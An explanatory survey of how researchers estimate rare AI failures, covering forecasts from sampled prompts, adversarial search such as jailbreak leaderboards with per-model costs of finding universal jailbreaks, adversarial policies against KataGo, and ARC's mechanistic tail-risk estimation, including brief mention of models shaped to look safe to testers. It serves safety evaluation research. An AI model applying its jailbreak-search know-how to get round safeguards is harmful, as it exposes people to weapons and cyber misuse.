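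Angell and colleagues could still predict the risk across all the paraphrases. They used 30% of them to predict the chance that the worst paraphrase in a new batch would exceed a given probability, and the predictions fitted the remaining 70% well. But this was an easy case, since a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups.

Searching for failures can also change how models rank. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, Mistral-7B was about 50 times as likely as the Qwen models to continue a plain request harmfully. When an attacker could choose the most effective of 18 known jailbreaks for each request, the probability of a harmful continuation rose to 78% for Mistral, 91% for both Qwen models, and only 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was also the safest of the four on plain requests, but those results did not predict which models would be most vulnerable to the attack.

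A forecast puts an upper limit on the average number of attempts a search needs. In the worked example, anyone who can draw prompts at random from the tested source and try each once will need about 750,000 attempts on average to get a harmful answer. Someone who already knew a prompt with an elicitation probability of 1.7% would need only about 60. The forecast does not give a lower limit, because it doesn't show how quickly a better method could find such a prompt, or whether prompts from other sources are more likely to produce harmful answers.

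Forecasts can still be useful for a fixed attack method whose prompts don't depend on the model's answers. The tester then samples prompts from the attack itself. Other researchers similarly extrapolate an attack's success rate from a small number of attempts to a larger one. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack prompts on a fixed budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, while always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time.

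The lock with 20 switches illustrates which failures can be forecast. Without feedback, 1,000 random settings would almost certainly all leave the lock closed, so a forecaster would have nothing to extrapolate from. If a dial shows the number of correct switches, the best of the 1,000 settings will typically have 17 right. A forecaster can then estimate from the readings how rare a setting with all 20 right would be, but a searcher can also use the dial to find that setting and open the lock.

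Elicitation probabilities can guide a search for failures in language models. Kapoor and colleagues replaced the judge's scores in an automated attack with their estimates of these probabilities, and the attack found at least one jailbreak more often on three of four models. On a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, for example, it succeeded in 73% of runs instead of 64%. An attacker who sees only the model's text would have to estimate these probabilities by repeated sampling. If a failure has a single exact trigger and similar inputs do not make it more likely, the forecast gives no warning of it.

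Jones and colleagues point out that search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place. A forecast from representative prompts is therefore better evidence about harm from ordinary use than a successful attack is. They suggest updating the forecast during deployment by tracking the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic. This could reveal a gradual change in how people use a model, but an attacker who needs only a few hundred attempts might succeed before the forecast changed.

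## The view that safety has to be tested by search

A forecast based on sampled prompts covers ordinary use, but it poorly predicts how soon someone will make a system fail by choosing inputs deliberately.

In July 2026, FAR.AI sent four models 360 harmful requests about weapons and cyberattacks, ten times each and in plain wording (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave a harmful answer to only one of the 360, so by this test they were equally safe. FAR.AI then tried 500 jailbreaks that an expert had put together. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 231 of them worked for at least three-quarters of the requests in some area of harm, such as explosives, while none worked that well on GPT-5.6 Sol.

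Researchers who hold this view conclude that testers must search for failures too, ideally with as much skill as likely attackers. They also argue that search is worthwhile even when nobody is attacking, because random testing can take too long to find failures that matter in ordinary use.

### Learning from weaker agents

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) give the example of a company that thinks one crash by its self-driving car would outweigh 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the rule of three, the car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a crash for the company to be 95% confident that it crashes less than once per 100 million miles.

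They tested the alternative on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drives a car around a randomly generated track and fails if it hits a wall. In the other, an agent controls a human-like body that starts in a random standing pose, and fails if the body falls over. A typical fully trained humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing one fall, a tester would need more than 300,000 random runs, more than the agent's entire training used.

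A search for such rare failures has little to go on, since nearly every run ends in success. Uesato and colleagues got round this by using earlier versions of the same agent, which failed far more often. The method has four steps:

1. During training, record each starting situation, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
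3. To test the finished agent, draw many random starting situations and run the agent only in the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat with new situations until the agent fails.

Scoring a situation takes almost no computation compared with running the agent. The table gives the average number of runs needed to find a failure, for the median of five agents.

| Task | Random testing | Guided search |
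|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

The median reduction was 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for the humanoid. The average search for a humanoid failure fell from 77 hours of computing time to six minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

A simpler method is to replay the situations in which the agent failed during training. This took about 10,000 runs to find a failure for the median humanoid agent. For one of the five humanoid agents, it found nothing, because the agent had learned to handle all of those situations but still failed in others. The predictor could find new failures because it had learned what makes a situation difficult.

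Uesato and colleagues use a simple model to explain why this can work. In the model, the probability of failure is the difficulty of the situation multiplied by the weakness of the agent. If an early agent fails 1,000 times as often as the finished one, it provides 1,000 times as many examples of difficult situations. The predictor may be badly wrong about how often the finished agent fails, but the search only requires it to rank situations correctly.

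The method therefore assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors. If late training removed the old weaknesses and introduced a new one, the predictor would send the search to the wrong places.

### Getting a failure rate from a search

A guided search finds failures much more often than they occur in use, but a tester can correct for this with the importance sampling described in the previous section. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary use, r(x) the agent's true probability of failing there, and f(x) the predictor's estimate of r(x). The tester draws situations at random and keeps each one with probability √f(x). If Z is the average of √f(x) over random situations, situation x comes up √f(x)/Z times as often in the test as in ordinary use, so each failure there counts as Z/√f(x). The average result is

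Σ [p(x)√f(x)/Z] × [Z/√f(x)] × r(x) = Σ p(x)r(x),

which is the true failure rate. The predictor cancels out, so its mistakes do not bias the estimate, as long as it never gives a probability of zero where a failure is possible. A poor predictor only makes the estimate noisier.

The fastest way to find a single failure is to keep testing the situation where failure is most likely. Estimating the failure rate also requires some tests in easier situations. Uesato and colleagues prove that, when the predictor is accurate, the least noisy estimate comes from weighting each situation's normal chance of being sampled by the square root of its predicted failure probability.

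For example, suppose that 1% of tracks are hard, and that the car crashes on one in 100 attempts at a hard track but only one in a million at the others. If the predictor is accurate, the tester keeps hard tracks with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.001. Hard tracks then make up about half of the tests, 50 times their usual share, so the tester counts each crash on a hard track as 1/50 of a crash. In 1,000 tests there will be about five crashes. The estimated crash rate is then (5 × 1/50)/1,000, or one in 10,000, which is very close to the true rate. In 1,000 random tests, the tester would see no crashes 90% of the time.

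In the driving experiment, 750 guided runs were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time, while random testing needed 11,000. The humanoid needed 15,000 guided runs or 510,000 random ones. These savings are smaller than for finding one failure, because the tester has to cover every kind of failure. Missing one kind would make the estimate too low, as it can with language models. In these experiments, the researchers could check the answer because their simulations needed little enough computing to run millions of times at random.

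Guided testing also helped choose between agents. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions of the humanoid agent, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the guided estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

Every situation in these experiments came from the ordinary distribution, so the failures could have happened in normal use, unlike some failures that an attacker finds.

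### Beating a superhuman Go program

KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2022. It learned by playing against itself, which might be expected to remove any weakness that an opponent could easily exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by training opponents solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo.

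During training, an opponent could run KataGo's neural network on any position but had no access to its weights. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies when planning its own moves. A new opponent would lose nearly every game against the full program and learn little, so it started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. Uesato and colleagues also used weaker systems to give their search some feedback.

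The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with lookahead turned off, a setting at which KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Training this opponent took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent won by getting KataGo to end the game too early.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that prevented this mistake and trained a new opponent against the patched program. The new opponent exploited a different weakness, which led KataGo to lose large groups of stones. It won all 1,048 games when the patched program used no lookahead, and 95.7% when the program used 4,096 steps of lookahead per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The original KataGo lost 72% of its games even with ten million steps per move. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

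Both opponents lose to human amateurs. The second opponent's strategy also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided to beat several of them. Versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack still had the underlying weakness.

KataGo's playing strength was therefore almost useless for predicting how easily a searcher could beat it. The same may be true of language models. In a talk on AISI's tests, Davies said that scores on capability benchmarks account for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks.

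### Measuring reliability by the time to find a failure

If a system rarely fails on ordinary inputs, developers need another way to tell whether it is improving. One option is to measure how long people take to make it fail. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) did this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* with a system that continues short stories. A language model suggested the next sentence, and a classifier was supposed to reject any sentence in which a character gets hurt. The researchers treated every injury the classifier missed as if it were a catastrophe.

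The researchers trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly harmless ones. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that the classifier would accept, and the researchers added these to the training data. Next they added machine-written paraphrases of these passages, and then passages that contractors wrote using a tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. To make the comparison fair, they removed an ordinary passage for each one they added.

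The table gives the average time that contractors took to find a new failure.

| Contractors | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The remaining failures were also milder, and more of them implied an injury without describing one. But on the ordinary test, the first and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 injurious passages from the usual source. Readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones with either classifier.

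Two misses in 2,447 are consistent with a true miss rate from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so this test could easily have failed to detect a halving of the rate. It therefore cannot show whether adversarial training made ordinary failures rarer. The search times do show an improvement, but only against attacks similar to those in the training data.

The result also depends heavily on the searcher's tools. A contractor with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the final classifier, while one without it had needed 20 minutes to fool the first. The better search tool therefore offset most of the gain from adversarial training.

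### Putting a price on a jailbreak

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, Timm and colleagues collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from published research and online forums. These techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and the 500 that the expert had chosen.

Their 360 requests cover five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so they tested in three stages. A jailbreak first had to work on at least four of eight requests in an area, then on at least half of another 24. If it passed both stages, the researchers ran it on all 72 requests in that area and called it universal if it worked on at least 75% of them.

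| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert choices | Spending per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The prices in the table are the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to make sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries combinations in random order, gives each a quick test on eight requests, and runs about 100 to confirm any that look promising. The estimate is roughly

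cost per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried,

with a correction for successful jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. By this measure, a jailbreak for one area costs $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Biology is the exception, since the random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models.

If the attacker skips the quick test, the price for Gemini 3.1 Pro rises to between $1,900 and $6,200. The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on the attacker's method, but the models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried.

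Where the search failed, the rule of three gives a minimum price of $14,200. This minimum is the same for every model and area where the search failed, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also assumes that the attacker picks combinations at random from the same techniques, but on Gemini 3.1 Pro the expert's choices were about 26 times as likely to work as random ones.

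The number of jailbreaks is probably too low. People checked 600 of the answers and found that the automated judge had missed 24% of the successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of the failed ones. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would typically score about 69%, too low to count as universal. However, the judge did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

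FAR.AI ran these tests in June and July 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. In results from November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These are success rates per attempt, so they do not show how hard it would be to find a universal jailbreak by search. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public tests with a new test of whether refusals hold under common attacks.

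### Success rates, effort and severity

Many studies of jailbreaks report only an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack works. In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues showed how much this figure depends on the way researchers measure it. They tried eight attacks on three open models, with 50 requests each. One attack ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but last, with 2.7%, when a language model assessed the answers. The researchers read one model's 50 answers to this attack and found that 31 merely restated the request.

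The number of attempts also matters. On one model, an attack that could collect up to 25 answers per request beat one limited to a single answer by 32 percentage points. When both could collect five, the first attack lost by 50 points. The researchers also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend that studies define success explicitly, check their judges, give competing attacks the same number of answers, and report how failures accumulate over repeated attempts.

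*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring an attacker's effort by the computing used. It reports that safety training increased the effort attacks required overall but left some kinds of harm much easier to obtain than others. AISI's experts found a similar difference. According to Davies, they needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. A single measure of effort for a model can therefore hide that some kinds of harm are much easier to obtain.

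A price also says nothing about how much damage a jailbreak can do once someone has found it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed a way to grade this in November 2026. As Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports, the scheme considers what capabilities a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. It resembles CVSS, a scoring system that security teams use for software flaws. Anthropic had already drafted a severity scale with partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity project, and published it on June 30, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*

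Ease of use should be graded separately because a jailbreak that costs $14,000 to find may cost nothing to copy. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. They argue that researchers still lack a safe and reliable way to report what they find.

### What a failed search proves

The main objection to testing by search is that a failed search shows only that one searcher found no failures within one budget. Someone with a better method might still find some.

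KataGo's history supports this objection. Its self-play training was a long search for ways to beat KataGo, and it used more than 700 times as much computing as Wang and colleagues used to train their first opponent. The extra computing did not make up for a search method that missed the weakness this opponent found, perhaps because the same network played both sides.

FAR.AI's test also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because they were too expensive to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. Attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting to them, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol's resistance to 1,500 fixed jailbreaks is limited evidence of how they would fare against a determined attacker.

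Supporters of testing by search reply that a search that takes little effort can still show that a system is unsafe. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard, which an insecure model may still pass. A model that fails is vulnerable to attacks that other developers already know how to stop.

A weak search can also help predict what a stronger one will find. Across five areas of harm on the two weaker models, the success rates of random and expert-chosen jailbreaks had a rank correlation of 0.93. The expert did better mainly by exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. But both sets of jailbreaks used the same 67 techniques, so the correlation is not evidence about attacks that use new ones.

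Developers can also search with advantages that outsiders lack. Uesato and colleagues used records of the agent's training, which an attacker would not normally have, and a developer can inspect a model's internal workings for signs that an attack is close to succeeding. If the developer's search is much stronger than any attacker's and finds no failures, that is real evidence of safety. But it is hard to know that the search is stronger, because an attacker may have an idea the developer has not thought of.

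Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and worked on both the Go study and the leaderboard, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against misuse but has become less so, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. The developers of the two models that withstood attack had spent more than a year building and testing several layers of safeguards. Their results suggest that repeated searching and fixing can make failures much harder to find, even though a failed search doesn't show how many remain.

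## The view that rare failures should be estimated from a model's internals

Researchers using sampling or search learn about failures by producing them, or at least answers that come close. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that the failures that matter most may be too rare for either method. It proposes calculating their probability from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output.

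The lock with 20 switches is a simple example. With the cover off, an engineer might see that the bolt moves only when all 20 levers are up, and that each switch works one lever. A random setting puts each lever up half the time, so the engineer can calculate, without trying any settings, that a random one opens the lock with probability (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576.

### The red team as a distribution

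ARC's example is an AI assistant that suggests actions for engineering projects. A few suggestions might be catastrophic, which means that they must never happen even once. A second program, the *catastrophe detector*, reads each suggestion and outputs 1 if it would cause large-scale harm and 0 if not. If M(x) is the assistant's suggestion for project x, C is the detector and D is a distribution of projects, the quantity to estimate is

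P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

This is a *tail risk*, the probability of failures too rare to appear in an ordinary test set. ARC assumes that developers can use the detector in training but can't check every suggestion with it after release.

Developers usually have a red team look for inputs that cause failures, and then they retrain the model on whatever the team finds. If failures are rare enough, the team finds none, and developers have nothing to train on.

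ARC therefore treats the red team as a probability distribution over inputs. The team's ideas, tools and luck determine what it tries, so every input has some probability of coming up. If the team makes 10,000 independent attempts without success, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in 3,300 on its success rate. The true rate could be one in a million or one in a trillion. At one in a million, someone who repeated the team's method a few million times would probably succeed, while at one in a trillion they almost certainly would not. ARC wants to tell these cases apart without waiting for a success.

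### Twenty features and the presumption of independence

Suppose the detector flags a suggestion only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once. For each of these, an analyst finds a *feature* inside the assistant, a pattern of internal activity that makes suggestions extreme in that way. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, ARC estimates the probability that all 20 are active together as

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

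No one could measure such a probability by sampling, but a few thousand samples are enough to measure each 1% rate.

Multiplying the features' rates is correct only if the features are independent, meaning that knowing some are active does not change the probability that the others are. Suppose one input in 1,000 is of a kind on which each feature has a 90% chance of being active. On all other inputs the chance is 0.91%, which keeps each feature's overall rate at 1%. Any two features then have a correlation of only 0.08, but all 20 are active together on about one input in 8,000, so the estimate of 10⁻⁴⁰ is too low by a factor of about 10³⁶.

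ARC generally presumes independence until it finds a reason in the model's structure not to, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on finding those reasons. In this example, the analyst would have to discover the special kind of input, or whatever inside the model responds to it.

### Modelling activations layer by layer

A neural network works in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, its *activations*, to the next. ARC joins the assistant and the detector into one long network that outputs 0 or 1, then estimates how often it outputs 1:

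1. Describe the distribution of the inputs.
2. Work out roughly how the first layer's activations vary, and keep a simplified description of their distribution.
3. Do the same for each later layer, using only the description of the layer before.
4. Read off the probability that the final output is 1.

The simplest useful description is a normal distribution, which needs only a mean for each activation and a covariance for each pair. Suppose 100 units each receive an independent standard normal input, pass it on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. The next layer adds up their outputs, and a total above 70 counts as a failure. Each output has a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341, so the total has a mean of 39.9 and a standard deviation of 5.84, which puts the threshold 5.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the total were normally distributed, it would exceed the threshold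 about once in eight million inputs.

The true figure is about one in 570,000, or 14 times as high. The outputs can be large but never negative, so high totals are more common than under a normal distribution.

ARC considers the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how earlier layers reached their results. In one of its examples, the first layer passes on the input x together with h(x), the answer to a complicated yes-or-no question about x. The second layer recomputes h(x) and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. A simplified description cannot capture how h(x) depends on x, so the method treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a probability of one half that they agree.

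The other flaw concerns combinations of activations that no input can produce. If the description includes them, a network that checks its own computations will appear to fail some checks that it always passes. But excluding them makes the estimate the exact failure rate for some distribution of real inputs, so it can be above zero only if that distribution already contains a failure. ARC suggests keeping only summary figures, such as averages, without requiring them to come from any actual distribution.

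### Tests on small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods of both kinds on transformer language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were strings of random tokens from eight distributions, including English words, Spanish text, Python code and hexadecimal characters. As a stand-in for a real failure, the researchers used cases where the model ranked a particular token as the most likely to come next.

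For each model and input distribution, the experiments used 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs gave the true probabilities, but each estimation method had a budget of only about 65,000 runs. With that budget, plain sampling would usually not produce the chosen token even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs, searching for strings that made the target token more likely. One adjusted each position in the string separately, and the other accounted for interactions between tokens.

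The other two methods used the model's internals and did not need to find a string that produced the token. The simpler one fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition*, split the model's final activations on each input into two parts that were uncorrelated across inputs. It treated the parts as independent, so it could combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. This turned 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial samples, and a shortcut avoided checking them one at a time.

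Both importance sampling methods beat quadratic logit decomposition on average. The method based on score gaps was barely better than making the same guess for every token. The importance sampling method that adjusts each position separately worked better on the smaller models, while the one that allows for interactions between positions worked better on the larger ones. Importance sampling might have had a larger lead with more advanced versions, which ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges the researchers did not try.

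Parulekar and Liu object to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. The measure could not score an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester facing a real rare failure would not have. When Parulekar and Liu scored the unadjusted estimates on the same tasks, quadratic logit decomposition came closest to matching their own method. They say it tends to overestimate because it assumes that the two parts are independent, even though uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

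Wu and Hilton's tests were also far from realistic. They drew each input token independently and estimated the probability of a single output token, which a developer could simply block. Harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or a series of actions.

They nevertheless argue that methods based on internals are worth developing, because in some cases nobody can find a failure but its probability is easy to calculate. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits. Suppose the failure is an output that starts with 40 zeros. Finding one takes about a trillion attempts, because nobody knows how to steer the output. But the output bits behave like coin flips, so the failure rate is about 1/2⁴⁰, or one in 1.1 trillion.

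Estimates from internals could also be useful in training. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because importance sampling has to find failures first. If developers could instead train the model to lower an estimate based on its activations, they might remove a failure that nobody had seen.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025, ARC adopted the more precise goal of doing at least as well as random sampling with the same amount of computing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) conjectures that a *mechanistic estimate* can always do this. Such an estimate comes from a model's weights and does not assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed samples. This conjecture is called the *matching sampling principle*.

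Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs, and a rough analysis suggests that its average output is zero. Someone runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate counts the 100 known outputs and leaves the rest at zero, which gives about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, this estimate is far too low. ARC replies that behaviour so regular must have a cause in the weights, and that the estimator should receive a description of that cause, called an *explanation*. The explanation is meant for an algorithm, so it may be as long as the network and just as unreadable to people.

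To state the principle, let M(c, x) be the network's output, where x is a random input and c is a context that specifies which average to estimate. For every type of network there should be an estimator G that works for any weights θ, given a suitable explanation π whose length is at most proportional to the number of weights. For every error tolerance ε, G must meet three conditions:

- It takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
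- Averaged over random contexts, its squared error is no greater than that of sampling:

  E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M(c, x)].

- It is mechanistic.

The right-hand side is the average squared error from sampling 1/ε² inputs, so ε = 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 runs. The context is included because, without it, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

ARC expects to do much better than sampling when a network has a lot of structure. Suppose a detector raises the alarm only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analysis of the weights shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. It would take about 10¹⁸ samples to see one alarm, but only about three million to see each condition about once.

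The principle guarantees only that an explanation exists, so ARC also has a version in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training. This would at most roughly double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. ARC has not proved either version or formally defined "mechanistic".

### Cumulant propagation in random networks

The most complete result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026). The paper covers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Its algorithm uses the weights of one particular network to estimate the network's average output over all inputs, without running it on any of them.

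The method, *cumulant propagation*, improves on the normal approximation by keeping more information about each layer. *Cumulants* are numbers that summarize a distribution. First-order cumulants are the means, second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure skewness. Higher orders capture finer departures from a normal distribution, whose cumulants above the second order are all zero.

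The algorithm starts from the cumulants of the inputs and updates them at each step of the network. When the network multiplies activations by weights and adds them up, an exact rule gives the new cumulants. When the network applies a nonlinear function to each activation, the algorithm approximates that function with polynomials and uses them to calculate the new cumulants. The algorithm drops cumulants above a chosen order K to limit computation. The estimate is the first-order cumulant of the output.

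The example of the 100 units shows how much the extra cumulants can matter for a rare event.

| Cumulants used | Estimated probability of a total above 70 |
|---|---|
| First two (normal distribution) | 1 in 8 million |
| First three | 1 in 1.7 million |
| First four | 1 in 790,000 |
| True value | 1 in 570,000 |

Wu and colleagues prove that their method needs less computation than sampling when a network is wide enough. If each layer has n units, one run takes about n² operations. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach an error of ε, or about n²/ε² operations in total, while the best version of their method needs about n/ε². The proof applies to networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between them, and only when ε is small compared with 1/n.

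The experiments used networks with 256 units per layer and the same kinked function as the example. For the same number of operations, the algorithm's mean squared error on networks with two hidden layers was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's, and on networks with four it was 10 to 100 times lower. On networks with eight, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on very deep networks.

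They also tested the algorithm on rare events by estimating how often a value in the last layer of a four-layer network exceeded a high threshold. The algorithm used about as much computing as 5,695 samples. For events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695, its typical error was under 30% of the true probability, while sampling did worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm outperformed every other method in the comparison until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

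These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on other steps, so the advantage in running time is less certain. A greater limitation is that the networks are untrained. Their weights are random, so they cannot contain failures caused by training. The researchers did train one tiny network by repeatedly lowering a mechanistic estimate of its error. This worked slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's accuracy is guaranteed only for random weights. ARC has since launched a public contest with the platform AIcrowd to improve the algorithms, again on random networks.

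### Trained networks and hidden structure

Training makes parts of a network depend on each other in ways that a presumption of independence does not account for. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which was trained. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one researcher's personal account, describes the plan for larger models. Developers would monitor training, record each new structure as it forms and add it to the explanation. They would then estimate the probability of catastrophe and train the model to reduce it. According to the account, ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of turning structure into an explanation, and continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

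An objection from cryptography is that code can hide what it does. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. According to ARC, this would let someone scramble a program so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them would reveal no more than running the model. ARC again proposes watching the training, while the structure is still forming. That could help the developer but not an outside tester who receives only the finished weights.

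Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary program is at least NP-hard, even if the program has not been deliberately scrambled. ARC replies that it does not need accurate estimates for every program. Training also uses limited computing power, so if it produces a model that deliberately causes harm, a parallel process with similar computing power might be able to record the information that went into that behaviour.

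In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi doubts that this can work. Some facts have no explanation inside a model, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack" in its training text, so the estimator has to accept them as given. But then it might also accept as given that the model always behaves well when asked, which is what it should be checking. In a 2026 reply, an ARC researcher wrote that the estimator may now take only facts about the data as given and must explain everything the model computes. For example, it should be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing a queen hurts the program's chances, more accurately than by having the program play games.

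### The missing detector

A perfect estimate of how often the detector raises the alarm is useful only if the detector recognises catastrophes, and ARC does not know how to build such a detector. Its default proposal is to use a weaker AI model that developers trust. The weaker model would have more time than the stronger one, could query the stronger model about its suggestions, and would flag anything it did not understand.

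A much more capable model might still find harmful actions that the weaker one could not recognise. The estimated risk could then be close to zero while the real risk was high. The detector would also have its own adversarial examples, harmless actions that it mistakes for catastrophes. If these were more common than real catastrophes, they would dominate the estimate.

ARC has put little work into this problem because it considers the estimation itself more likely to fail. It hopes to build a better detector through *mechanistic anomaly detection*, a method for telling whether an action looks harmless because it is harmless or because the model selected it to look harmless. In 2026, ARC wrote that it had mostly set this work aside and that nobody had yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture.

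### A fixed distribution and a free searcher

All the results so far use an input distribution that is fixed before estimation begins. Wu and Hilton used independent random tokens, and Wu and colleagues used normally distributed numbers. Real prompts follow no known formula, so developers would have to learn the distribution from examples. ARC accepts sampling for this purpose because training may have shaped the model to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the world's data that way.

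Someone searching for a failure doesn't have to draw prompts from any of these distributions. Suppose a model fails only when a prompt contains one particular 20-digit code. A perfect estimate of the failure rate on random digits would be one in 10²⁰, but anyone who has the code could cause the failure in one attempt.

ARC proposes searching over distributions of inputs instead of single inputs. One program adjusts the distribution to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, while training adjusts the model to lower it. The program never has to produce a failure. If it fixes the first ten digits of the code correctly and leaves the rest random, the failure rate rises from one in 10²⁰ to one in 10¹⁰. Sampling would still find no failures, but a sufficiently accurate estimator would detect the change.

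Such an estimator would work like the lights on the lock. Anyone with access to it could find the whole code in at most 200 estimates by trying each possible value for one digit at a time. This would help developers remove the failure, but it would equally help an attacker who had the weights. Estimates this accurate cannot always be feasible, because if the model stored only a scrambled version of the code, as computers do with passwords, an efficient estimator of this kind could break the scrambling.

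ARC acknowledges that its estimates would miss some failures. A model might fail only on an input that the red team does not know about or cannot produce, such as the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. Any distribution the team could write down would give that input a negligible probability. ARC hopes to handle such cases by including in the estimate whatever the model has learned about its future inputs, but it has no method for doing so. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one ARC researcher listed the risk that such tiny estimates get "lost in the noise" among the objections that worried him most.

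## How success grows with the number of attempts

The simplest way to search for a failure is to send random variations of the same harmful request until one draws out a harmful answer. This is the weakest kind of search because it doesn't use earlier answers to choose the next attempt. But any attacker can do it unless the provider limits attempts, so its success rate is a lower bound on what better methods can achieve.

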